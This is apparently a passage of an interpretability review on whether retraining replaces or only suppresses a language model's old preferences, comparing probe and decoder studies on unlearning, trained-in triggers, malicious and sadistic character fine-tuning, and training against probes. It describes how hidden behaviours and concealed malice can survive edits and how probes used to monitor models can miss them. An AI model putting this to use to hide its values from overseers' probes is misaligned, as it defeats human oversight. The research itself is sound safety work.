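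A decoder of this kind can extract more than a probe for a label. The researchers who introduced RMU used linear probes to look for the right option in multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and found little after unlearning. RMU also appeared to remove more knowledge than its rivals on the ordinary version of that test, with 31.2% of answers correct, against 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO (guessing among four options would give 25%). But when Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote the questions to require free answers and trained decoders, RMU leaked substantially more than NPO or SimNPO. Goel and colleagues also measured little shared information after RMU, but they too used linear probes for a simple label.

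The generative decoder is linear at each step, since it computes one weighted sum of activations per token in the vocabulary. Its advantage over a multiple-choice probe, which predicts a single letter once, comes from predicting an answer word by word. After each word, the model's lower layers process the question together with the answer so far, so part of an answer can lead the model to compute the rest.

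For verbatim news text, there was a large gap between what the unlearned models output and what decoders could recover from their activations. In one MUSE task, the model sees the start of an article and has to continue it. The original model scored 56.3 for overlap with the real continuation, the model unlearned with NPO scored 0.3, and those unlearned with two other methods scored 0.0. Decoders still recovered a considerable amount from several layers. The contrast is weaker on TOFU because the unlearned models' answers still contained some of the knowledge, scoring between 15.6 and 22.4 compared with the original model's 26.7.

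Unlike Goel and colleagues, Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the original, not with a model that never saw the forget set. One MUSE question in their paper is about the year in which, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answers 2004, while a decoder at layer 28 produces the correct year, 2005. But the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the article might well work out the date. Overlap scores have a similar weakness, since even unrelated news passages share some words in the same order.

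The decoder may also learn part of the content during its own training. If questions about the same author fall on both sides of the 80/20 split, the decoder can learn that author's nationality or genre from the training questions and reuse it in the test. Splitting by author would prevent this. Hewitt and Liang's warning about flexible probes applies here because an output layer for a model such as Llama 2 7B has more than 100 million weights.

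Some evidence suggests that the decoders get their answers more from the model's activations than from their own training. When Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model to resist the decoders, later fine-tuning restored less of the forgotten news text than it did after the other methods. That would be surprising if the decoders had learned most of the answers in training.

A utility is a single number, so a linear probe is still the natural first test for old preferences. If the probe finds nothing after an edit that acts directly on activations, as RMU does, researchers could train a decoder to produce the original model's choice and its stated reasons from the edited model's activations. They should train the same decoder on a model that never had those preferences, as a control.

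### A trigger that outlasted its behaviour

An informal experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct resembles a preference edit more closely, because the researcher trained a behaviour into the model and then trained it away. Each prompt contained an invented user's biography and asked for an explanation of some topic. The researcher trained the model to include the word "surprise", or a variant of it, when the biography met a condition defined by a decision tree over details such as gender, employment, education and age. After 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time.

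Linear probes used the activations at the first token of the reply to predict whether the condition held. They were fitted on 1,000 prompts and tested on 500. Before the model learned the rule, the probe at the best layer was 74% accurate. Some of that accuracy is unsurprising, since gender alone is easy to read and correlates with the condition. After the model learned the rule, the probes were 100% accurate from layer 13 onward.

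The researcher then fine-tuned the model on ordinary explanations only, whatever the biography contained. The model almost stopped using the word where the rule had required it, but new probes still detected the condition about 90% of the time. After longer training on 10,000 examples, probe accuracy at the best layer averaged about 85% over two runs.

Learning the rule raised the probe score 26 points above the 74% baseline. Of those points, 16 remained after the behaviour had gone and 11 after the longer training. The internal signal therefore outlasted the behaviour but weakened. This result falls between pure suppression, which would have kept all 26 points, and complete removal, which would have kept none.

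The researcher considered the experiment weakly designed and found the 90% accuracy hard to interpret. The model may already have used details such as age and gender for other purposes, which complicates the baseline. Meaningless invented attributes would have made a cleaner test. The training also changed only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and full fine-tuning of a larger model might remove more.

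A preference edit also differs in what the model has to learn. When the researcher trained the behaviour away, the model did not learn a new use for the biography, so whatever detected the condition could stay in place without interfering. If a developer reverses a preference, the model has to produce a different ranking from the same descriptions. The old evaluation would then interfere with the new one and might erode faster.

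### From knowledge to values

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, describe a value, compassion for animals, as suppressed. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. A separate model scored the answers to 30 English questions in which animals' interests were at stake, such as how a farmer should manage wild horses.

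The compassion-trained model scored 60.2%. It scored 65.2% after coding training, which was not significantly different, and 35.7% after helpfulness training. A form of reinforcement learning, with different helpfulness data, produced lower scores of 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that the compassionate values "may be suppressed rather than destroyed". They rely on earlier work which argued that fine-tuning changes the kind of task a model infers from a prompt and leaves its underlying abilities in place. But elsewhere they describe helpfulness training as overwriting moral representations, which would mean the values were replaced. They did not examine activations, and either suppression or replacement would explain a fall from 60.2% to 35.7%.

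They also tested the models in other languages, although the fine-tuning data were all in English. In those languages, the score fell from 38.6% to 22.9% after helpfulness training. This was a smaller fall in percentage points than in English, which they interpret as a sign that the damage was greatest in the training language. But the model lost about 41% of its score in both cases. This suggests that the training altered something the languages share, though it may have either blocked the old value or changed the value itself.

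It is also unclear how much of the compassion training's effect survived in the answers, because the comparison does not include the ordinary Llama model without the compassion texts. If that model would also have scored about 36%, helpfulness training had removed all of the texts' effect on the answers. If it would have scored 10%, about half of the effect remained, and only the other half could have been suppressed.

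The compassion-trained model is public, so other researchers could measure its choices between outcomes for animals and test whether the old utilities are still readable after helpfulness training. The ordinary Llama model never saw the compassion texts, so it would provide the control that most unlearning studies lack. The researchers would also have to check that the retrained model still gives sensible answers in general. Its score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training, so some of the apparent loss of compassion may be because the model became worse at answering questions.

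## The case that retraining replaces the old preferences

Retraining could replace the old preferences by reusing the direction that encoded them. If a model that preferred a kayak to a horse were retrained this way to prefer the horse, its earlier layers would write the new preference along that direction in place of the old one, and the old ranking would be gone.

A frozen probe applied to the retrained model should follow the new preferences if retraining replaces the old ones in this way, but should keep following the old ones if training has only suppressed them later in the model's computation. The most direct evidence comes from Gilg and colleagues, who applied frozen probes to two kinds of retrained model. One result favours reuse of the old direction, while the other fits replacement and suppression about equally well.

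### A direction that follows preferences

Gilg and colleagues measured preferences by showing models two tasks at a time and having them choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections, which included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Their probes predicted the utilities of new tasks with correlations of about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

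A probe could do well on such a test just by recognising the kinds of task a model likes. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. A model may represent ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. An evaluative representation should change when the model's preferences change, even if the task stays the same.

They tested this by changing preferences with prompts. After a prompt such as "You adore cheese", changes in the probe's readings for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 to 0.88 when the subject and the type of task conflicted, as with a maths problem about cheese. In a finer test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character love or dislike a subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out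 of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

They also gave Gemma a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty. Without the prompt, the probe's readings were 4.52 lower for harmful tasks than for harmless versions of the same tasks. With the prompt, the readings were 1.15 higher for the harmful tasks. On Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

These experiments show that a prompt can make an old direction track new preferences without any retraining. The old preferences haven't been replaced, though, because the model's weights are unchanged and deleting the prompt brings the old choices back. A reading that follows the new preferences therefore shows what the model computes along that direction in the current context, but not whether it could still compute the old ranking in another.

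### Steering along the direction

Reuse of the direction matters because the direction influences what the model chooses. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation vector, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

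The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints make the result look somewhat better than it is. The size of the effect also depends on the layer, peaking at layer 23 and collapsing above layer 35. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, found a shift of only about 17% on choices where the model was already undecided.

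Gilg and colleagues could also use steering to make Gemma choose helpful tasks when its prompt told it to play a cruel character. This is hard to explain if the direction only encodes how closely the model follows its instructions.

When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction entirely from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. They suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions. If so, the old ranking might survive in other directions even after training has put the new ranking on this one.

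The second limit is that steering failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest shift at the usual strength was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for positive and negative states in language models, notes the same contrast but still counts the study as progress towards showing that models weigh options on a common scale when they decide. Nobody has shown that the direction influences choices in Qwen, the model that Gilg and colleagues trained to be sadistic.

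### Characters trained into the weights

The better test of replacement uses models whose weights have changed. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take on a character, such as a humorous, caring or malevolent one. A model first learns to favour answers that fit a short written description of the character over its usual answers. It then trains on texts in which it describes itself in character.

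Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of the public Llama-3.1-8B versions of these models on 1,000 tasks, without a persona prompt. They then applied a frozen probe from the original Llama to each variant. For comparison, they used the correlation between the original model's utilities and the variant's. A frozen probe that still recovered the old ranking perfectly would have that same correlation with the new utilities.

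The frozen probe did better than this for all 11 variants. The gain was largest for a variant that Maiya and colleagues had trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. The variant's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but at 0.25 with the probe's readings.

Gilg and colleagues reported the best of five layers for each variant, which helps the probe slightly but can't explain a gap of 0.39 on 1,000 tasks. The direction evidently no longer carries just the old ranking. The natural explanation is that training partly rewrote what the model computes along that direction, which would mean it replaced the old preferences by reusing the direction that had carried them.

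There is another explanation, in which the direction has lost part of the old ranking without gaining any of the new one. Let g measure how engaging a task is and h how harmless it is, with both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and unrelated to each other. Suppose the old and new utilities are

o = 0.6g + 0.8h

n = 0.6g − 0.625h + other influences

where the other influences bring the variance of n to 1. The correlation between o and n is 0.36 − 0.50 = −0.14, the same as for the malicious variant. Now suppose that training stops the model from registering harmlessness along the old direction and does nothing else to it. The frozen probe then reads only g, and its correlation with the new utilities is 0.6. It beats the comparison easily, although all it reads is a surviving piece of the old ranking.

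Comparing harmful and harmless versions of the same task, as Gilg and colleagues did under the cruel prompt, could separate the two explanations. If the new values use the old direction, the harmful version should score higher along it when the malicious variant prefers that version. If the direction has only lost its sensitivity to harm, the two versions should score about the same.

The published correlations also leave the fate of the old preferences almost completely open. If the readings correlate 0.25 with the new utilities, and the new utilities correlate −0.14 with the old, the correlation between the readings and the old utilities must lie within

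(0.25 × −0.14) ± √((1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.14²))

which runs from −0.99 to 0.92. The same probe that picks up some of the malicious variant's preferences could therefore still be reading the original model's preferences very well. Gilg and colleagues don't report that correlation, though they would need only the readings and utilities they already have to calculate it.

Other work makes it plausible that later training in general reuses what earlier training built. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions associated with character traits, taken from early in a model's pretraining (its first long phase of learning from text), still steered the same traits after all the later stages of training. The paper concludes that the later stages inherit these directions rather than rebuild them.

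*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers a similar hint about preferences. A probe on Gemma's activations from before its chat training predicted the chat model's utilities on unfamiliar topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the chat model itself. The gap was largest on topics such as harmful requests, mathematics and coding, where developers concentrate later training. Training may have sharpened an evaluation the model already had. The paper also raises the possibility that the earlier activations only described the tasks, and that the model learned to base its preferences on that description during training.

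In both cases, however, the surviving feature is a direction, which can remain even after all the model's old rankings along it have changed. Evidence that training preserves directions is therefore compatible with the loss of the old preferences.

### The sadist

In their other retraining experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half from a sadistic character and half from models trained to give harmful medical or financial advice. The retrained model chose the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs and refused in only 4%. Its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed within about a point of the original's, so the training had not simply damaged its general abilities.

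The researchers compared the two models on 1,207 tasks. Each model's own probe predicted its own utilities fairly well, but neither probe worked on the other model:

| Probe fitted on | Applied to | Compared with the utilities of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.94 |
| Sadist | Sadist | Sadist | 0.71 |
| Original | Sadist | Sadist | −0.10 |
| Sadist | Original | Original | 0.05 |

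Gilg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the original one. This is a reasonable conclusion about the new preferences, but it does not show that the old ones have disappeared. If the sadist's ranking has its own directions, training is less likely to have overwritten the original ranking, which could remain where it was.

The numbers fit that possibility well. If the old ranking survived untouched and the frozen probe still read it with a correlation of 0.94, the probe's correlation with the sadist's utilities would be about 0.94 times the correlation between the old utilities and the sadist's. Gilg and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two sets of utilities for Qwen, but it is probably negative, because the sadist ranked topics in roughly the reverse of the original order. It was −0.146 for the cruel character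 they created by prompting Gemma. If Qwen's value were the same, the frozen probe's correlation with the sadist's utilities would be −0.14, close to the −0.10 they found.

The fourth row doesn't settle the question either. If training added a new direction for the sadist, a probe fitted on that direction would predict little in the original model, whether or not the old ranking survived in the edited one. We would therefore expect the same table whether the old preferences were still fully readable or the frozen probe now read only noise. Comparing the frozen probe's predictions with the original model's utilities would distinguish the two cases, since the correlation would be near 0.94 in the first and near zero in the second.

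Part of the failure to transfer may also come from the persona prompt, which the researchers used for the sadist but not for the original model.

The earlier report shows how large that part could be. When the unmodified Gemma was given a prompt describing a sadist, the default model's probe correlated −0.16 with the resulting utilities. Transfer failed completely even though the model had not been retrained and so had lost nothing. The later study got 0.243 for the same character with somewhat different tasks and measurements, so the result evidently depends on details of the set-up. Gilg and colleagues could have repeated the measurement without a prompt, because they had left the persona prompt out of half of the sadistic training examples so that the character would not depend on it.

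The sadist is even harder to compare with the Llama characters because Qwen is about fifteen times larger and sends each token through only some of its parts. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may have to represent different sets of preferences in a shared space, while larger ones can keep them separate. If they are right, replacement through reuse should become less common as models grow. But the two experiments also used different characters, training methods and prompts, so they can't show that size caused the different results.

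### The kind of training matters

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all kinds of retraining as the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested how several kinds of training affect a model's beliefs, using both frozen and refitted probes. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then examined false claims those people would have accepted, for example that an invisible aether carries light waves.

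They trained probes to separate true from false statements about ordinary facts. They refitted a probe on each retrained model and scaled its readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented the false claims as the model's own statements, challenged the model, and checked whether it stood by them.

| Training | Shift from false towards true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
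|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| The method of Maiya and colleagues | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row used a different set of claims, including denials of historical atrocities. The second row is the most relevant here, because Gilg and colleagues' Llama characters came from the same kind of training. The model defended most of its character's false beliefs, yet its internal evaluation of them moved only about an eighth of the way towards true. For beliefs, then, this training changed the model's behaviour much more than its internal evaluation, which is closer to suppression than to replacement.

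Preferences may be less robust than beliefs. Predicting a lot of modern text requires the knowledge that there is no aether, so many parts of a model's training reinforce that fact. Far less of the training reinforces a preference for one harmless task over another. The third row suggests that deeper changes are possible, and half of the sadist's training examples were of a similar kind.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found that malicious fine-tuning had rotated the truth direction by roughly 55° (a cosine of about 0.58 between the old probe and the refitted one). The old probe still showed shifts at least as large as the refitted one did, so the rotation did not create the effect in this case.

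*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall during fine-tuning while the behaviour it is meant to detect persists. The warning concerns training that deliberately lowers the probe's score, which is likely to make the model's representations drift more than an ordinary preference edit would. Even so, a frozen probe's failure to detect a preference is weak evidence that the preference has gone.

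Refitted probes can also mislead. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of three to four billion parameters with six common methods for teaching preferences. All six methods used versions of the same public collection of answers rated for quality. Before and after training, they fitted new probes at every layer to tell the preferred answer in a pair from the rejected one.

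PPO and SimPO left the best probe's accuracy almost unchanged. On Llama-3.2-3B, it went from 84.4% before training to 84.7% after PPO and 84.6% after SimPO. KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad one at a time, raised it to 95.8%. Sinha and colleagues drew the probe's examples from each method's own version of the data, which may account for part of the rise. DPO, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, lowered accuracy to 80.3% on Llama and from 89.0% to 84.7% on Qwen3-4B, but made no difference on the third model.

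The fall under DPO matters because the probe's labels were the preferences that DPO was teaching. If training meant to strengthen a preference can make it harder to read, a similar fall for an old preference doesn't show that training erased it. Sinha and colleagues attribute the fall to a rotation of features that the original and trained models share, but they did not intervene on those features to check. A refitted linear probe should be able to follow a simple rotation of the whole space, so the explanation would have to involve features moving relative to one another.

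Another method, ORPO, lowered probe accuracy on Llama further, to 78.6%, and weakened many shared features. But it also cut the model's average score on a general conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Training can make a preference unreadable by damaging the model, which developers probably wouldn't consider a successful replacement.

### The test that is missing

None of these experiments tested whether the original model's utilities can still be read from the edited model. Gilg and colleagues compared their frozen probes with the new utilities but did not refit a probe to the old ones. Sinha and colleagues refitted their probes, but to public ratings of answers, which may not match what the models preferred before training. Sturgeon and colleagues used the method closest to this test, but applied it to beliefs rather than preferences. As of October 2026, no published study appears to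 have run the test on preferences, though one may have been missed.

The malicious Llama variant would be a good place to start. Its old and new utilities are slightly negatively correlated, so a probe that read only the new ones would score slightly below zero against the old ones. A clearly positive score would have to come from either a surviving preference or the content of the tasks. Researchers could first correlate the frozen probe's existing readings with the old utilities. Then they could refit a probe on the variant's activations, ideally with several thousand tasks instead of 1,000, and compare it with a text-only baseline.

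If retraining replaces the old preferences and reuses their representation for the new ones, the frozen probe should predict the new utilities even after the researchers control for the text, and neither probe should predict the old utilities better than the text alone does. If the refitted probe did predict them better, that would count against replacement, unless the model had only stored how training changed each task's utility.

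To study beliefs, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary facts, which the training had left alone, and then applied them to the claims it had targeted. Researchers could also check preferences this way, by fitting a probe on tasks that the original and edited models rank alike and applying it to pairs whose order flipped. If the probe ranked those pairs in the new order, that would be good evidence that the edited model uses the same evaluative direction for its unchanged and new preferences, even if training has rotated that direction. The check could still miss an old ranking stored along a separate direction.

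Results would be easier to interpret if retraining changed a single value instead of giving the model a whole new character. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a method for this. For existing pairs of answers, a language model judges which answer each of 66 values would favour, and researchers then tune models on the pairs for one value. A model edited this way should keep most of its other preferences, so testing the probe on those would show whether it still works on the edited model at all, which the sadist experiment could not establish.

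## The case that old preferences would be readable either way

A probe might predict the old preferences from the edited model's activations even if retraining had replaced them completely, in which case its success would not be evidence of suppression. First, the edited model still represents what each option is, and much of the old ranking may follow from that. Second, it may also represent preferences that it doesn't act on. Third, the old preferences shaped a frozen probe's weights, so the probe can reproduce some of the old ranking on almost any model that is given the same options.

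Researchers can check all three points, which are about how much a good probe score proves. The points don't imply that the old preferences are gone, because they would still hold for a model that had kept those preferences intact.

### Rebuilding the ranking from descriptions

Unlearning studies mostly use facts that nobody could work out from the question. An invented author's name may hint at her country, but it doesn't reveal the title of her third book. Goel and colleagues' probes couldn't even identify which authors a developer had chosen to remove when the model had never seen those authors. So if a decoder finds the title in an unlearned model's activations, the obvious explanation is that the unlearning left it there.

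A preference is usually easier to reconstruct, because it depends on what the option is. Suppose the original model's utilities followed the rule

old utility = 0.8 × enjoyment − 0.2 × care needed

and that it represents the kayak with enjoyment 1.5 and care 1, and the horse with enjoyment 1.75 and care 5. The old utilities are then 1.0 and 0.4. After retraining, the rule is

new utility = 0.2 × care needed

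which gives 0.2 and 1.0, so the horse wins. The edited model no longer computes the old sum anywhere. But it still represents enjoyment and care, if only because it has to answer ordinary questions about kayaks and horses. A refitted probe with weights of 0.8 and −0.2 recovers the old utilities exactly.

This argument applies to real preferences only to the extent that descriptions predict them. Gilg and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns a text into a vector of numbers. They fitted a linear probe on its output to predict the utilities derived from Gemma's or Qwen's choices. Nobody had trained this encoder to have those preferences, so if its output predicts part of the ranking, a probe could probably also recover that part from a model that had lost the preferences. Probes on Gemma and Qwen themselves did better than the one on the encoder, by a wider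 margin on unfamiliar topics. The encoder's representation of the text therefore accounts for some of the ranking but not all of it.

The encoder did especially well on harm, where developers have the most reason to retrain a model. Without a persona prompt, it scored the harmful versions of tasks 3.23 lower than the harmless ones, while the probe on Gemma scored them 4.52 lower. When both read only the user's message, the encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did. A researcher who found a similar gap in a model retrained to be malicious might conclude that its old aversion to harm was still there, although a text encoder could have produced much of that gap.

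The encoder tracked a change of preference less well than Gemma's probe did. Under the prompt describing a cruel man, the probe scored the harmful versions higher, but the encoder, given the same prompt, still scored them 1.01 lower.

Results from Gemma's early layers also suggest that much of a probe's accuracy comes from information that describes the task. A probe on layer 2 already predicted utilities with a correlation of about 0.6, against a peak of about 0.83 near the middle of the model, so it explained roughly half as much variance as the best layer's probe. A model can do little to evaluate a task in two layers, so the early score probably comes mainly from the task's topic and wording.

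A retrained model may also keep a general distinction between good and bad that helps a probe. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found that many kinds of evaluative judgement run along one dominant dimension in various models. Consistent with this, Gilg and colleagues' preference probe on Gemma scored true statements above false ones, with averages 1.9 standard deviations apart, even though it had been fitted only to choices between tasks. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% of the time. The text encoder was also competitive at separating true statements from false ones. Few edits would stop a model from distinguishing truth from falsehood, or help from harm, and a probe could use those distinctions to recover any part of the old ranking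 that agreed with them.

### Replies that people preferred

If a probe could read a set of preferences from a model that had never held them, that would show directly that a readable preference need not be one that survived retraining. Studies that probe models for human preferences come close to this, because the labels come from people's choices, which the model need not share.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its stack of layers four times for every token. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies from an assistant. Kirin left the model unchanged and fitted a linear probe on 32,000 pairs of replies. The probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 other pairs, compared with 64.9% for a small neural network and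 52.9% for a predictor that used only the replies' lengths and the sizes of their activation vectors.

These numbers replace much higher ones from the first version of the paper, which reported 95.2% for a neural evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. Its accuracy was 64.7% when Kirin scored each pair in both orders. The linear probe's test set had contained mirror images of its training examples. A later version cut long conversations off at the end, which made 8% of the test pairs identical and lowered the probe's score by four to five points. Anyone who probes for old preferences using pairs of options could make the same mistakes.

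Kirin doesn't say whether Ouro's own training included HH-RLHF or similar data, so the model may already have learned something about these preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) provide a better comparison in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They fitted probes on pretrained models, before any preference training, and on the developers' chat versions of them. Nectar and UltraFeedback are two more public collections of rated replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the probe picked the preferred reply, first for the pretrained model and then for the chat version.

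| Model | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 77.7 → 79.4 | 62.6 → 62.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 79.0 → 80.4 | 60.2 → 62.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 75.3 → 76.3 | 62.1 → 60.0 |

The largest change is 2.1 points, within the uncertainty of the estimates. The probes read people's preferences about equally well from the pretrained models and from the chat versions, even though only the chat versions had gone through training meant to make models favour replies that people like. If gaining a preference has so little effect on how readable it is, losing it might have little effect too.

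Pretrained models could still have memorised published ratings. To rule this out, Galatolo and Beloucif tested Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar. The probe picked the preferred reply 78.3% of the time, which memorised ratings can't explain. Differences in length may account for part of the score, since Galatolo and Beloucif found that length contributed to the probes' errors on Nectar.

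Neither paper compares its probes with a separate text classifier, so it is unclear how much simple features of the wording help the probes. This hardly matters for the present argument, because the probes don't need a model trained to hold the preference, whether they detect simple cues or subtle judgements of quality.

However, the modest accuracy on HH-RLHF limits the argument. Some of the shortfall is noise in the labels, since people agree with each other on only about 63% of these pairs. But a model's own choices can be much more consistent. If a probe recovered 85% of an edited model's old choices on similarly close pairs, and a probe on a model that had never held those preferences recovered 61%, description would be a poor explanation for the difference.

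One of Galatolo and Beloucif's results also suggests that training can make a preference harder to read even if the model still understands the options. The result comes from PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. In pretrained models, the average activations for preferred and rejected replies were clearly separate, but in the chat versions they were much closer together or no longer distinct. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that preference training erases the structure that corresponds to less mainstream preferences.

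If Galatolo and Beloucif are right, old preferences would not always be readable after retraining, and finding them in an edited model would be more informative than the argument from description implies. But their evidence is a distance between averages, which is a poor guide to what a probe can read. On the standard collections, preference training increased that distance by up to 40%, while probe accuracy hardly changed. They don't report probe accuracy on PRISM in the chat models, which would be more relevant.

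### Preferences a model represents without holding

An edited model might keep its old preferences as information about what an earlier version of itself, or a typical chatbot, would choose. Similarly, someone who no longer likes sweet wine may remember exactly which bottles they used to like, and could rank them correctly for a friend but still order something dry.

Language models represent some preferences they don't hold. In *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), probes on the activations of several models picked out values associated with different political parties in a number of countries. Probes with shuffled labels or random weights performed near chance. No model could hold every party's values at once, so each must represent at least some of them as other people's.

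Galatolo and Beloucif found a gap between what a model's activations contain and what its answers express. They gave five chat models a written rubric and asked which of two HH-RLHF replies was better. The models agreed with the human choice between 47.2% and 51.2% of the time, about what guessing would give, yet linear probes on their activations scored between 57% and 62%. The largest model agreed with 89.9% of the ratings on Nectar, so it wasn't simply bad at comparing replies.

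They take this to mean that the models' activations contain a preference signal that their answers don't fully reveal. They may be right, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned what these particular people liked from 500 labelled pairs, while the models had only the rubric. Automated improvements to the rubric's wording made little difference. The probe may therefore have built the preference from features such as politeness and detail, without the model representing it as anyone's preference.

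Remembered preferences complicate the definition of suppression, which requires that the old preferences could drive choices again. An instruction to choose as the earlier version did might make them do so. But a prompt can also make a model choose like a miser, even if it never had a miser's preferences for retraining to suppress. The definition is useful only if it excludes cases in which the model needs to be told whose preferences to follow.

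To test whether an edited model retains a memory of its old preferences, researchers could choose an unrelated model whose utilities are about as predictable from the text as the old ones, then fit a probe to each set of utilities on the edited model's activations. If both probes did equally well, the old preferences would have no special status inside the edited model. If the old preferences were clearly easier to read, something would have survived from the original model, although it might still be only a memory.

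Gilg and colleagues ran a related check on personas they had created with prompts. They removed the part of the probe's readings that could be explained by the utilities of the active persona and of the persona used to fit the probe, then compared what remained with the utilities of the other personas. The default assistant was the second-closest match, behind a persona devoted to mathematics and level with two others. In this experiment, then, the default's preferences were no more visible than those of several personas that had never been the default. They should have shown through whichever persona was active if, as some people think, every persona is a mask over a single underlying agent. Retraining might give a different result.

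### What a frozen probe brings with it

A frozen probe has an additional problem, because researchers fit it to the old utilities before applying it to the edited model. In the data they fit it on, an option's description usually correlates with the model's evaluation of that option. The probe may use both, and the descriptive part will still predict the old utilities after the evaluation has changed.

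Suppose the activations contain a descriptive reading d and an evaluative reading e, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the fitted probe adds them in equal parts:

s = 0.5d + 0.5e

In the original model, e is exactly the old utility, and d correlates 0.8 with it. The probe's score s then correlates 0.95 with the old utilities, which looks excellent. Now suppose retraining replaces the evaluation, so that e is the new utility, unrelated to either d or the old one. Nothing of the old evaluation remains. Yet s still has a correlation with the old utilities of

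0.5 × 0.8 / √0.5 ≈ 0.57

Controlling for the new utilities makes the problem worse because it removes the part of s unrelated to the old ranking and leaves d. The partial correlation rises to 0.80. Researchers would need a text-only baseline that captures d to discover that nothing else is left.

Gilg and colleagues' persona experiments suggest that this effect can be large. When they applied a probe fitted on one persona to another, its readings correlated 0.67 with the first persona's utilities but only 0.43 with those of the persona guiding the model's choices.

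A probe's accuracy on its own persona doesn't show how well it will transfer to others. The probe for a slacker persona, which avoids effort, was the most accurate at predicting its own persona's utilities but transferred worst to the other personas. The probe for a contrarian persona showed the opposite pattern. How much effort a task takes is often obvious from the text, so the slacker's probe may have learned mainly to recognise long or difficult tasks.

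One remedy is to fit the probe on several personas' preferences. A descriptive feature that correlates with one persona's likes will often fail to predict another's, so the fit should favour features that follow the active evaluation. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on personas left out of the fitting rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. If researchers fitted a probe this way before retraining a model and then kept it frozen, it would be less likely to reproduce the old ranking from descriptions alone. It would also be more likely to follow the new preferences, so it would be better for detecting that the old preferences had been replaced than for finding remnants of them.

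The same difficulty affects probes that appear to survive retraining. Tsatsos tested frozen probes for harmful requests, which kept almost all of their accuracy despite rotations of up to 35°. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request begins with "How", and these rotated by similar amounts under training on a stronger model's reasoning texts. The rotation alone therefore doesn't show that the models preserved their understanding of harm and only moved it slightly.

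Some of the preserved accuracy may come from the wording of the requests, which makes it harder to interpret. Changing the model doesn't affect a classifier that sees only the text, and it can't lower the part of a probe's accuracy that relies on the same cues, as long as the model still represents those cues similarly. The size of that part varied with the data. The first set of requests, XSTest, uses alarming words in both classes, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. On this set, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the probes on the models before retraining scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

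Tsatsos then tested the same classifiers on OR-Bench, a set of requests from other authors. The text-only classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840, which left the probes ahead by 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful. Where the lead was only 0.03, a frozen probe could keep most of its accuracy even if the model had preserved little about harm beyond the wording.

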